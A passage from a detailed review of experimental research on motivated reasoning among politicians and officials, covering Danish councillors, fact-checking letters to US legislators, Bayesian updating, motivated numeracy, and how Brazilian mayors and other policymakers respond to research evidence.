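In practice, changing the criterion may well matter more than misreading the evidence. A council employee can replace raw counts with percentages, but she can't tell councillors whether test scores matter more than well-being. Most policies also do well on some measures and badly on others. A thorough report may therefore not settle an argument, because the more outcomes it covers, the more likely each side is to find one that supports its view.

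People seem to do this less when politics isn't involved. Christensen ran nine tests on new political science students at Aarhus, who rated the importance of information comparing their own degree programme with one at another Danish university. They had recently chosen the programme, so they had a decision to defend. In all nine tests they rated the information as more important when it favoured Aarhus, but the effects were small. One was statistically significant, two were marginally significant and six were not significant. Students are not politicians, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that political attitudes influence people more than the wish to have chosen well.

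The school-ranking result also comes from the same group of politicians. Christensen's dissertation confirms that this experiment, the table experiments and the demand for reasons were all part of one survey of 988 Danish councillors in late 2014. Only the reading times come from a later survey.

### What has reduced bias

Researchers have had some success with discussion, warnings about fact-checkers and clearer tables. Of these, they have tested only the warnings on elected politicians, and that experiment measured what the politicians said in public, not how they interpreted evidence.

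The work on discussion comes from *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019), which surveyed 2,878 staff of the World Bank and of Britain's Department for International Development, which ran the country's foreign aid. These staff are unelected, prepare and carry out policy for others, and are formally required by their employers to be impartial. Some saw the skin-cream table from the American experiment, and 65 per cent read it correctly. Others saw the same numbers in a table about whether raising the minimum wage increased the incomes of the poorest 40 per cent, and only 45 per cent answered correctly. Staff who wanted more equal incomes did better when the figures favoured the minimum wage, and staff who accepted larger differences did better when the figures went against it. The estimated difference between opposite ends of the ten-point scale of views on income equality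 is roughly 13 or 14 points, much smaller than the gaps among Danish councillors.

Banuri and colleagues then tested 81 economists at the British department's annual retreat for its economists. In the morning, they answered the minimum-wage question alone. In the afternoon, they answered it again in random pairs after a brief discussion, and accuracy rose by 12 per cent. Discussion made no difference on a second problem, in which people took more risks with a disease treatment if the question mentioned deaths than if it mentioned lives saved. The researchers suspect that talking helps when there is a right answer that one person can show to another. The minimum-wage question has such an answer, but a choice between a safe and a risky treatment depends on preferences.

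This is weak evidence that discussion reduces motivated reasoning. Everyone had seen the table that morning, and no group answered alone a second time, so the improvement could come from practice, as the researchers acknowledge. Pairs can also outperform individuals without any reduction in bias. If half the economists were right on their own, and a partner with the right answer could always convince the other, three quarters of random pairs would get it right. The reported improvement is also in overall accuracy, which doesn't show whether the economists' views about inequality influenced their answers less. Finally, colleagues from one profession at a retreat are a friendlier audience than political opponents on a council.

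In *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, Nyhan and Reifler (2014) randomly divided 1,169 state legislators in nine American states into three groups. Between August and October 2012, during the election campaign, one group received three letters warning that a bad rating from a fact-checker could damage their reputations and their chances of re-election. The letters mentioned that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had a branch in their state, and included examples of its lowest rating, "pants on fire". According to Poynter (2013), one line read "Politicians who lie put their reputations and careers at risk". A second group received letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of political statements, and a third received nothing. The legislators may have disliked the warning, as only 21 per cent of those who got it returned the enclosed acknowledgment card, compared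 with 34 per cent of those who got the neutral letter.

By election day, PolitiFact or the press had challenged the accuracy of 5 legislators in the warned group (1.3 per cent) and 22 in the other two groups combined (2.8 per cent). The warning seems to have cut such challenges by about half. But at the other groups' rate, about 11 warned legislators would have been challenged instead of 5, so the result depends on roughly six people. The main test gave a p-value of 0.028, but it was one-sided, meaning it tested only whether the warning helped. A two-sided test would give about 0.056, just above the usual cut-off. The difference in PolitiFact ratings alone was not significant even with the one-sided test.

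Nyhan and Reifler found no sign that the warned legislators got less press coverage, so the letters probably didn't just make them speak less. But the legislators may have made fewer specific claims that anyone could check. The experiment also didn't measure their beliefs, so a legislator who badly misread a report on schools but decided not to quote it would count as a success.

A reminder of public scrutiny improved American legislators' behaviour, while a demand for reasons made Danish councillors more biased. The difference may be due to the audience each group had in mind. Legislators satisfy a fact-checker by being accurate. The Danish councillors were picturing an opponent they had to persuade, and a person can try to win an argument without being accurate. This is only a plausible guess, because the two experiments differed in many other ways, including the country and what the researchers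 measured.

The most striking reduction in bias came from a change to the table. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) studied members of the British public. Participants saw a table like the skin-cream one, with invented figures on whether support for Islamic extremism had risen or fallen in German towns that relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms. The researchers compared people with high and low scores on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which covers attitudes to authority and tradition. Everyone answered the question twice, the second time with help.

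In the first of two experiments, the help was a short text that went through the calculation and gave the resulting percentages. Overall accuracy rose from 53 to 63 per cent, but the bias shrank only slightly. The researchers suspect that many people didn't read the text. In the second experiment, they put the percentages in the table, next to the counts. Without the percentages, 64 per cent of the high scorers answered correctly when the figures linked the relaxed rules to more extremism, but only 31 per cent did when the figures linked them to less. With the percentages, 64 and 62 per cent answered correctly. The gap almost vanished, entirely because high scorers got better at reading the answer they presumably didn't want. Among low scorers, whose bias ran the other way, the gap fell from 19 points to 13.

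Each of these percentages is based on only about 40 people, so the exact figures are unreliable. Gustafsson and colleagues also had no group that saw the table twice without any help, so practice may explain some of the drop in bias. It is unlikely to explain all of it, though, because participants in the first experiment also saw the table twice and stayed about as biased as before.

Other attempts to make figures easier to interpret have had mixed results, and seem to work when they leave people almost nothing to work out. Baker and colleagues kept the raw counts but chose numbers with a more obvious difference between the two rows. People made fewer mistakes, but the bias fell only a little, perhaps because they still had to work out the rates. Gustafsson and colleagues also describe an experiment by Dieckmann, Gregory and others in which people saw a forecast given as a range, such as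 500 to 9,000 fewer assaults if citizens could carry concealed guns. People tended to think the end of the range that suited their views was more likely. A simple drawing showing that the middle values were the most likely reduced this tendency substantially.

The benefit from percentages is encouraging for council employees who write reports, and it fits Christensen's suspicion that the five-row table failed because it took too much effort to interpret. But everyone who benefited was a member of the public. The demand for reasons also helped the public but backfired with politicians, so researchers would have to test clearer tables on councillors before promising much benefit from them.

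Clearer tables would do little to prevent changes of criterion, since one school would still have better test scores and the other happier pupils. A council could try agreeing on how much each goal should count before anyone sees the results, though none of these experiments tested that. Judging by the councillors who saw only "school A" and "school B", the two camps would still disagree about how much test scores and well-being should count, but they would be disagreeing about the purpose of schools.

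## Whether the misreading is bias or reasonable inference

The old objection that prior beliefs could explain apparent cases of motivated reasoning applies to these experiments too. A councillor who still prefers public schools after reading one contrary table may be reasoning soundly. The objection has led researchers to dispute whether most studies of motivated reasoning can detect it.

### What one contrary result should do

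Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, where a probability of 90 per cent becomes 9 to 1:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing this evidence if the belief is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the belief is false.

Suppose an official is 90 per cent sure that public schools are better than private ones. She then reads a study that finds private schools are better, and studies of this kind get the right answer 70 per cent of the time. The study had a 30 per cent chance of finding this if she is right and a 70 per cent chance if she is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 30/70, so her odds fall from 9 to 1 to about 3.9 to 1, and she should still be about 79 per cent sure that public schools are better.

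A colleague who started out 10 per cent sure of the same thing should drop to about 5 per cent. Both have drawn the correct lesson from the same study, but they disagree almost as much as before.

More evidence should bring the two officials' views closer together. Each further independent result of the same kind multiplies the odds by 30/70, so after five results in all the first official should be only about 12 per cent sure, and her colleague close to zero. If she is still at 79 per cent, she has either stopped taking in new evidence or has some reason to think the results should count as fewer than five.

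### What the Danish councillors had to answer

This defence works for the question of whether public schools are better. But the Danish councillors only had to say which of two invented schools performed better in a table. Someone who is 90 per cent sure about public schools in general can still see that the private school in a table had a larger share of satisfied parents.

The Danish researchers concede that Bayesian updating might explain their school and road results, if councillors combined the figures with what they already knew about the two sectors. They think motivated reasoning is more likely, because they had asked councillors to judge only from the information provided.

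If a reader can't do the arithmetic and has to guess what a table shows, it makes some sense to guess that it shows what she would expect. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, found an example of this among 1,500 Americans. One of their tables, on a subject they had chosen for being non-political, compared how often Covid and flu patients had a dry cough. About 86 per cent of participants took the table to show that the cough was more common with Covid, whether or not it did. Since no party had a stake in the answer, expectation alone seems to have been enough to produce a large misreading.

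The councillors' misreading is harder to explain as reasonable inference. They knew that the schools were invented and needn't resemble real ones, and most of them could read the same numbers correctly under neutral labels. But one of the questions used to measure their attitudes, whether private providers could do public jobs better and more cheaply, is partly about facts. A high score could therefore reflect a preference for private providers, an expectation that they would do better, or both.

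The experiment with one, three or five rows of evidence is harder to reconcile with the objection. If councillors were answering from their general beliefs, five contrary results should have moved them much further than one, and the gap between the camps should have shrunk, but it grew. The researchers' conclusion that Bayesian updating cannot explain this seems slightly too strong, because the growth was statistically significant in only one of four comparisons, and a reader who gets lost in a long table might sensibly rely more on what she expected. Even so, the gap didn't shrink, which counts against the idea that councillors were simply weighing the evidence.

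### Shared errors and distrusted sources

The official could reply that the five results aren't independent. If one rehabilitation centre accepts only the easier patients, it will look good for every kind of injury, and she may learn little more from five rows of figures than from one. If the rows share all their errors, she should stay at 79 per cent however many she reads.

She could also doubt the source. Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, point out that information far from what a person already believes may seem implausible, which can make it rational to distrust it. Suppose the official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the office producing the studies is slanted and always reports in favour of private schools. Otherwise it is right 70 per cent of the time, as before. Bayes' rule then gives these percentages:

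| Contrary results so far | Sure of public schools, independent and trusted results | Sure of public schools, one possibly slanted source | Sure that this source is slanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 20 |
| 1 | 79 | 84 | 42 |
| 2 | 62 | 81 | 66 |
| 3 | 41 | 81 | 81 |
| 4 | 23 | 83 | 89 |
| 5 | 12 | 84 | 93 |

If the office producing the studies may be slanted, the official can, without making a mistake, be slightly more confident in public schools after the fifth contrary study than after the second. An honest office would occasionally have found something in favour of public schools, so the unbroken run is mostly evidence that the office is slanted. Her colleague who favours private schools should also become more suspicious, though less than she does, and end up about 62 per cent sure that the office is slanted.

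A person can ignore a lot of evidence without being biased if her original suspicion of its source was fair. People often discount warnings from companies that stand to gain from them, sometimes rightly. But if she suspects only the offices that bring bad news, she is already biased when she decides which sources to trust.

An official who distrusts the table can say that it shows the private school doing better and that she doesn't believe the figures. Her distrust doesn't justify misreading the table as showing that the public school did better.

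### Why wishes and prior beliefs look alike

Alan Gerber and Donald Green brought the problem to political scientists' attention in *Misperceptions about Perceptual Bias* (1999). They set out a formal model covering both biased and unbiased learners, and argued that many classic studies couldn't separate the two because they didn't account for what people already knew. *Motivated Reasoning and Information Aggregation* (2025), by Acharya, Park and Zaidman, lists Gerber and Green's model among those in which the biased learner misperceives or distorts evidence that goes against his beliefs.

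Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later tested whether people become surer of their views after seeing evidence against them. That reaction would be hard to defend as reasonable unless people had special grounds to distrust the evidence. In three large survey experiments, published in 2018, Guess and Coppock found no sign of it. The result rules out a rather extreme kind of bias, but people who shift their views toward the evidence may still shift them too little.

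The political scientist Andrew Little formalizes this difficulty in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*. According to the paper, in a natural model of how people form beliefs, anyone influenced by wishes has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an imaginary unbiased person who starts from different beliefs but responds identically to any evidence.

Suppose that, on the evidence alone, an official would consider public and private schools equally likely to be better (odds of 1 to 1), but loyalty multiplies her odds for public schools by nine whenever she forms a view. She then says there is a 90 per cent chance that public schools are better. After one contrary study, the evidence alone would give odds of 3 to 7, but loyalty again multiplies them by nine and she says 79 per cent. After five such studies, all independent, she says 12 per cent. She gives the same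 answer at each step as the unbiased official in the first example, so nobody who sees only her responses to studies could tell the two apart.

This depends on how wishes affect beliefs. Acharya and his co-authors use a different formula, in which a person's belief is a weighted average of what the evidence supports and what she would like to be true. If the wish gets 80 per cent of the weight, the same official starts at 90 per cent but falls only to 86 after one contrary study and to 80 after five. She now differs clearly from an unbiased official who trusts the studies, but looks much like the suspicious official in the table, who ended at 84.

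The psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue that many studies infer motivated reasoning from too little evidence. As Lilley and Wheaton summarise their argument, evidence that goes against people's politics usually also goes against their factual beliefs. A study in which partisans call unwelcome evidence weak therefore can't show that they do so because it is unwelcome.

In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, Dan Kahan, who led the skin-cream experiment, also defines bias by comparison with Bayes' rule. On his account, the wish to fit in with one's group shapes both what a person already believes and how much weight she gives to new evidence. Her earlier beliefs then seem to determine that weight, when in fact her loyalty to the group shapes both. The definition is clear, but it is still difficult to tell from her answers whether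 her earlier beliefs or her loyalty determined the weight.

Bias is harder to distinguish from reasonable inference when officials change their criterion than when they misread a table. A councillor who is sure that public schools are better might reasonably suspect any measure on which those schools do badly. Danish councillors who gave more weight to test scores because the public school was ahead on them may have been rationalising, or they may have been using what they already believed to check an unfamiliar measure. Misreading a table is stronger evidence of bias because the tables had a right answer.

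### Tests that separate the two

In *The Fake News Effect*, the economist Michael Thaler (2020) kept prior beliefs from affecting the comparison. He asked people to estimate a politically sensitive number by choosing a value that they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message saying that their estimate was too high or too low, and judged whether the message was true. Given their own estimates, the two messages should have seemed equally trustworthy. But people trusted the politically welcome message more, on subjects including immigration, crime, climate change and gun laws.

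This is hard to explain as reasonable inference. But officials rarely get evidence as odd as a message that their own best guess is too low.

Lilley and Wheaton used more ordinary facts and let participants set the standard for how much those facts should change their views. They surveyed about 2,000 Americans on nine issues. On climate change, for example, some participants learned that 19 of the past 20 years had been the hottest on record according to NASA, while others said what they would think if that were true. People who imagined the facts reported views quite different from those of a control group, but people who received them as true had, on average, the same views as the control group. The failure to change was greatest when the facts were unwelcome.

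The comparison assumes that people can predict their own reactions. They may like to think of themselves as open-minded, as Lilley and Wheaton suggest, and so overestimate how much a fact would change their views, which would explain part of the gap. Asking people for their hypothetical view first made them more consistent when they saw the real fact, but only on that exact question, and some of the effect had faded a week later. A council that wanted to commit itself before seeing results would probably have to be very specific.

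The test most relevant to politicians varies the order of information. An unbiased reasoner should reach the same belief from the same facts in any order. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, gave Americans information about real ballot propositions. In one experiment, learning which party's supporters backed a proposition had no more effect before the other information than after it, so there was no sign that party loyalty had distorted how people read that information.

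In a second experiment, participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposition. Those who learned their side only after reading the information were about 7 per cent more likely to say they would vote for the proposition if assigned to argue for it than against it. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12 per cent. The extra effect can't come from prior beliefs, because the sides were random. It seems to come partly from selective attention to points that helped their side, though Little and Nunnari found the best evidence for this in analyses they hadn't planned.

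This fits the Danish finding that councillors became more biased when they had to write an argument for an opponent. Little and Nunnari suggest that researchers worried about democracy should perhaps study politicians' beliefs more and voters' less. Their participants were ordinary Americans, so their study is a reason to run the experiment on politicians but can't replace it.

### Answers given out of loyalty

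People may also give a wrong answer when they know the right one. Opponents of an American president often report a worse economy than his supporters do. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2013) tested whether people believed the answers they gave by offering some of them a reason to be accurate, such as a bonus for correct answers. Bullock and colleagues (2015) paid people for correct answers and also for admitting that they didn't know. *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning* (Khanna and Sood, 2017) reports that such incentives cut the partisan gap by as much as half. Simply stressing the importance of accuracy worked about as well as offering another dollar.

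Khanna and Sood then applied the idea to the gun-ban table. They offered some participants ten cents for a correct answer, but announced the offer only after the table had disappeared. Participants couldn't go back and read the table more carefully, so any improvement had to come from how they answered.

Among people who wanted to ban concealed guns, payment removed the bias. When unpaid, 41 per cent answered correctly if the figures went against the ban and 55 per cent if they favoured it, compared with 57 and 53 per cent when paid. Among people who opposed the ban, the gap was 12 to 14 points with or without payment. A later experiment with a broader sample gave a similar pattern, though the improvement among supporters of a ban was smaller, about 7 points, and just short of statistical significance.

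Some of the improvement probably came from people who didn't know the answer and started to guess more evenly, so the effect of payment isn't an exact measure of lying. It does show that a biased answer needn't mean a biased reading, though it is puzzling that this held for only one side of the gun debate.

A second table, on the minimum wage, gave percentages instead of raw counts. Most people read it correctly, but opponents of a higher minimum wage did so 89 per cent of the time when they liked the result and only 62 per cent when they didn't. This suggests that percentages alone don't remove bias. Payment narrowed the gap from 27 points to 16, though that reduction could be due to chance. Supporters of a higher minimum wage did worse on the results they should have liked, which neither biased reading nor answering out of loyalty would explain.

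Participants also rated the gun study on a scale from 0 to 10. When paid for accuracy, they rated it 0.42 points higher if they liked its result, compared with 0.08 points higher without payment. Khanna and Sood infer that people who have to admit to an unwelcome result compensate by finding fault with the study. The difference between the two figures is too small to be sure of, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, paying for accuracy leads some people to discount a study they would otherwise have misread.

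The Danish researchers gave councillors no incentive to answer accurately, so some of the wrong answers may have been displays of loyalty. A payment of ten cents would be unlikely to motivate a councillor, but asking for accuracy costs nothing and seems to work on the public.

### Whether skill makes it worse

Kahan's original experiment supported two claims that people often conflate. The first is that political attitudes affect how people read a table, and the second, often called motivated numeracy, is that this effect is stronger in people who are good with numbers. Evidence for the first claim has held up fairly well, but evidence for motivated numeracy has not.

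Early studies that failed to find the effect of numeracy led to an argument about method. Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), questioned on its website whether one of them was a convincing replication. Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters suggested that such failures might come from small samples that didn't represent ordinary Americans.

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tried to address that criticism in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They preregistered the study (recorded their plan in advance) and used a random sample of 2,355 Americans, twice as many as in the original. One of the original researchers agreed that the sample was representative enough. Participants saw Kahan's four numbers in a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

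People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate people did better, and numeracy helped almost exactly as much with unwelcome results as with welcome ones. On gun control, the original topic, the gap was actually smaller among the more numerate half (2 points) than among the less numerate half (19 points), although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

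Stagnaro and his co-authors also asked whether prior beliefs could explain the political gap. After they accounted for what people already believed about the facts, answers that suited a person's politics still had an advantage of 8 points, and answers that matched earlier beliefs had a separate advantage of 6. Both political loyalty and prior expectations therefore seem to matter. However, a survey question measures beliefs only roughly, so some of those 8 points may reflect prior expectations. Without payment, some may also reflect answers given for show.

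Other studies of numeracy have mostly had similar results. Stagnaro and colleagues cite one independent team, in Australia, that reproduced the original pattern, six that did not, and three that had mixed results. They class *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Emil Persson and others, as mixed, whereas *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists it among the failures. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample*, found that attitudes affected how people read the evidence, but that highly numerate people weren't more polarised. A later study, *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, also found an effect of attitudes but was inconclusive about whether numeracy changed it.

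In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand compared people's final beliefs with the beliefs Bayes' rule prescribes. More analytical people ended up closer to the Bayesian answer, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people used analytical skill mainly to defend their political loyalties.

Attitudes don't always affect how people read data, either. In the week before the 2020 presidential election, Maguire and colleagues also gave their participants tables about lockdowns, masks, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Republicans and Democrats read the tables about equally well, even though they disagreed sharply about the pandemic.

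These results make it less likely that numerical skill causes politicians to misread evidence. They are weaker evidence about skill in argument, which politicians practise daily and numeracy tests don't measure. The 9-point gap also isn't directly comparable with the roughly 30-point gap found for Danish schools, because it is an average across American partisans, while the Danish figure compares councillors at opposite ends of an attitude scale.

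### What a better test would need

To isolate bias, researchers have to change what people want to be true without changing what they know. Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that this requires an experiment and that nobody has yet done it cleanly. The Danish labels don't quite separate the two, because the word "private" brings to mind both a councillor's dislike of private schools and what she has learned about them.

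Assigning people a side to argue is a better way to separate bias from reasonable inference. Researchers could randomly assign councillors to speak for supplier A or supplier B, telling half of them their side before they see the table and the other half afterwards. None of them would have earlier beliefs about either supplier. If those who knew their side beforehand more often misread tables that contradicted it, the likely cause would be that they wanted a particular answer while reading.

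The table would need one correct answer, as in Denmark. After removing the table, researchers would appeal to a random half of the councillors to answer accurately, which would show how many wrong answers were insincere. Asking separately what the figures show and whether the councillor trusts them would distinguish misreading the figures from discounting them. Another group could say what they expected the figures to show and then see the real labels, so that researchers could estimate how much of the remaining gap came from expectation.

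Such a test would need several hundred politicians, and it might still understate the bias, because a councillor would be less loyal to a side assigned five minutes ago than to one they had defended for twenty years.

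## When officials follow the evidence

The Danish councillors had to work out an answer from a table of invented figures. In several other experiments, officials received real research, usually with the conclusion already stated, and on average their beliefs or decisions changed. These experiments are the best reason to think that politicians are more open to evidence than the Danish results suggest.

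### Expert findings on three disputed policies

In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) surveyed local and state policymakers across the United States about needle exchanges (which give clean needles to people who inject drugs), genetically modified food and rent control. Lee presented them with established expert findings, and chose issues on which the findings would not always please the same party. For instance, evidence for needle exchanges is easier for most Democrats to accept, and evidence against rent control is easier for most Republicans.

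Officials' beliefs and policy preferences both moved in the direction of the evidence. They moved whether the findings suited their party or challenged it.

The change in preferences is more impressive than the change in beliefs. An official can repeat a finding she has just read without being persuaded by it, and even if she accepts what economists think about rent control, she could still want rent control in order to protect existing tenants.

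If motivated reasoning were at work, the officials who started furthest from the experts should resist the most. Comparing the same people's answers before and after they read the evidence is a poor test of this, because the most distant people can seem to move a long way when nobody has learned anything. People's survey answers vary a little from one occasion to the next, and someone who gives an unusually extreme answer the first time will probably give a milder one the second time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the answers are equally spread out both times, and r is the correlation between people's first and second answers, then:

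expected second answer = average + r × (first answer − average)

Suppose officials rate their support for needle exchanges twice on a scale from 0 to 100, with an average of 60 and a correlation of 0.8 between the two ratings. Those who first answered 20 will average 28 the second time, which is 8 points closer to the experts, even if they read nothing in between. Those who first answered 90 will average 84. The average for the whole group stays at 60.

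Regression to the mean therefore can't explain why officials moved towards the experts on average. Lee also compared both different officials and the same officials' answers before and after reading the evidence, and regression to the mean is a problem mainly for the before-and-after comparison. To tell how far the officials who started furthest from the experts really moved, researchers would need a group that answered twice without reading the findings.

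Even if the officials who started furthest from the experts did shift more than others, that wouldn't show they were especially open-minded. Officials who already agree with the experts have little room to move closer, and anyone who averages their old belief with the evidence will move further when the two are further apart.

Differences between the parties are also harder to measure than an average shift. If two parties are equally large, the margin of error for the difference between their reactions is twice the margin for the average reaction. A survey that measures the average shift to within 5 points can therefore measure the difference between the parties only to within 10. If one party moved 9 points and the other 1, the average shift would be 5 points, but the difference between the parties would not be statistically significant. Such surveys are therefore better at ruling out a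 large partisan bias than a modest one.

### Better informed and just as divided

*More Accurate, but No Less Polarized* (2021), by Lee, Brendan Nyhan, Jason Reifler and D. J. Flynn, compared the factual beliefs of government officials with those of the public. Officials were better informed than the public but just as polarised.

A gap between parties doesn't show whether either has read the evidence fairly. Bias can keep the gap open, but people can also draw the correct lesson and still disagree almost as much as before, like the two officials who read the same study of schools.

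The result also resembles one from Denmark, where councillors were better than the public at reading tables, but their attitudes affected their answers about as much as the public's did. In both countries, knowledge or skill seems to have raised overall accuracy without narrowing the gap between the two sides.

### Brazilian mayors and tax reminders

An official risks nothing by changing an answer in a survey, so it is more useful to know whether research changes what governments do. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments on this question in Brazil, where mayors have considerable power over local policy. Together, the experiments covered 2,150 municipalities.

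The larger experiment involved 1,818 mayors who attended a national convention in late 2016, shortly before starting their terms. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about research on reminder letters to taxpayers, a cheap way to collect more tax. An experienced Brazilian instructor explained how researchers evaluate policies, showed an example letter and presented the results of several studies. In one, from Peru, simple reminder letters had increased tax compliance by 10 per cent. Mayors left with a printed summary.

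The talk on tax research drew 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors. Hjort and colleagues compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, then scaled up the difference to allow for those who stayed away. Comparing only the attendees with the other mayors would be misleading, because mayors who choose to attend such a talk may be keener on collecting tax anyway.

Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers phoned mayors and local tax officials without knowing which mayors had received an invitation. About 32 per cent of the uninvited municipalities used some kind of reminder. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points, or about a third. The estimate is rough, with a margin of error from about zero to 21 points. Mayors and tax officials gave similar answers when the researchers analysed them separately, so mayors probably weren't just saying what the researchers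 wanted to hear. The session also had no effect on whether municipalities bought goods electronically, a topic it hadn't covered.

A change in policy more than a year later is much stronger evidence than a survey answer, but it is less clear how much of the change came from the research. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that some mayors may only have learned that reminder letters existed, and that a plain recommendation might have worked as well. They also chose a cheap, uncontroversial policy that was easy to carry out, and presented it at an event run by an organisation that mayors trusted.

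The experiment's main limitation as a test of motivated reasoning is that the mayors had good reason to like the finding. In earlier interviews, mayors had told the researchers that they wanted more tax revenue, and the finding gave them a low-cost way to raise it. They would therefore have reached the same conclusion whether they wanted an accurate answer or a pleasant one. The experiment shows that a lack of information can keep officials from adopting a useful policy, but it can't show how they treat unwelcome information.

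### How much weight officials give a study

The smaller Brazilian experiment measured in more detail how officials change their minds. The 764 municipal officials who took part, nearly half of them mayors and another quarter local legislators, estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores in their own municipality. Most then learned the result of a real study from Jamaica, Colombia or the United States and gave a new estimate. They answered privately on a tablet.

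The officials wanted this information. On average they were willing to give up 45 of their 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, worth roughly 36 dollars, to see one result. Their new estimates worked out at about:

new estimate = 0.68 × old estimate + 0.32 × study's result

An official who expected the programme to raise scores by 0.5 standard deviations, then read about a study that found 0.2, would typically revise that estimate to about 0.4. Hjort and colleagues could not say whether this was the right size of revision, because they hadn't measured how sure officials were of their original estimates.

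Officials' responses varied widely around the average. About 28 per cent didn't change their estimates, and 15 per cent moved in the opposite direction from the study. Some of this is probably rounding, since officials could answer only in steps of 0.1, but many may have ignored what they read.

Hjort and colleagues then tested for two kinds of bias. Officials gave about the same weight to results that were better than they expected as to results that were worse. If anything, they gave less weight to results that pushed an already high estimate higher or an already low one lower, which is the opposite of confirmation bias. The researchers warn that these tests are not very precise.

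The tests also concern what officials expected more than what they wanted. A mayor may expect a nursery programme to work very well without minding much if it works only fairly well. The Danish councillors' views on private provision were closer to a political commitment, and the Brazilian experiment had no comparable measure of what each official wanted the study to find.

Officials clearly paid too little attention to the size of the studies. This mistake has little to do with wishes, but it can lead officials who follow the evidence to rely too much on weak studies or too little on strong ones. The Colombian study had 1,420 participants and the Jamaican one had 130. Under some simplifying assumptions, Bayes' rule implies that the ratio of the weight on the study to the weight on the old estimate should have been about 11 times as large for the Colombian study as for the Jamaican one. It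 was only 1.8 times as large.

### Good news and bad news

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) did find that people preferred good news. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth worked on policy in government, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid organisations. None of these groups consisted of elected politicians.

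Participants spread their bets over the possible effects of an imaginary programme on school enrolment, so the researchers could see what they expected and how sure they were. They then saw charts of invented results, including one that was two percentage points better or worse than they had expected, and spread their bets again. Participants gave more weight to the new results when these were better than expected, by about 0.17 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the new results) to 1 (adopting them completely).

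They also reacted too little to the width of the confidence intervals, the ranges that show how uncertain a result is, though the evidence for this was weaker. In a simulation based on these errors, a biased reader of six studies would expect an effect of 4.5 percentage points, while an unbiased reader with the same prior beliefs would expect 4.1. The biased reader would also be too sure of the estimate.

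Many participants gave odd answers. Only 55 per cent of the estimated weights fell between 0 and 1, and when Vivalt and Coville looked only at these, the preference for good news was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Their result also doesn't clearly contradict the one from Brazil. The Brazilian estimate of extra weight on good news was close to zero, but its range of uncertainty extended up to about 0.15, while the range around Vivalt and Coville's estimate extended down to about 0.05, so a small preference for good news would fit both.

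Government staff were not significantly more biased than researchers or aid workers. They expected larger effects at the outset, and were more certain of them, despite knowing less about the programmes. Vivalt and Coville suggest that the groups began with different beliefs because they had seen different evidence, more than because they handled new evidence differently. People also responded more sensibly to a study's precision when they saw its sample size instead of a confidence interval. Anyone who writes reports for officials could easily make this change.

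### Briefing legislators

State legislators often have to take a position on bills they haven't studied. Adam Zelizer's *Legislating while Learning* (2018) reports an experiment on whether a short briefing changes what they do. Zelizer ran it while interning for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of legislators in an unnamed American state.

The experiment covered 76 legislators and 16 bills about military veterans. Each legislator received a private briefing on four of the bills, chosen at random, with a short written report on the problem, the current law, the proposed change and its cost. According to one report, military training courses could make students lose a public scholarship, and changing the rule would cost the state more than 200,000 dollars a year. Zelizer then checked which bills the legislators cosponsored, or publicly put their names to.

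Legislators cosponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1 per cent of those they were not. Most of the briefings made the bills look good, so this could mean only that legislators had noticed the bills. One bill, however, contained a serious drafting error, and the briefing on it was critical. Legislators who received that briefing were about 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor the bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it. The effect on votes was significant in a one-sided test, but the effect on cosponsorship was not. Zelizer also singled out this bill after the experiment, so the evidence is suggestive at best, though it is the experiment's best evidence that legislators paid attention to the content of the briefings. The bill passed after its sponsor fixed the error.

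The briefings mainly persuaded legislators who had often supported the same sponsor's other bills. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, a journal article on the experiment, Zelizer (2018) concludes that information "caused polarization" because it won over legislators already inclined to agree and did not change the others' positions.

Motivated reasoning could produce this pattern, but so could a threshold for cosponsoring. Suppose legislators cosponsor a bill once their support for it reaches 80 out of 100, and a briefing adds 10 points to everyone's support. A legislator who starts at 75 will sign, while one who starts at 40 will rise to 50 and still not sign. A researcher would see only the first legislator respond, even though the briefing moved both equally. Zelizer gives a similar explanation, and adds that legislators may reasonably put more trust in information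 about a bill from a like-minded sponsor.

Veterans' bills were also an easy subject. Zelizer chose them partly because both parties broadly supported them, and none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans. A one-page report would probably have much less effect when the parties were already fighting over a bill.

### Why the Danish results look so different

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show for certain which difference matters most. The table lists the main differences.

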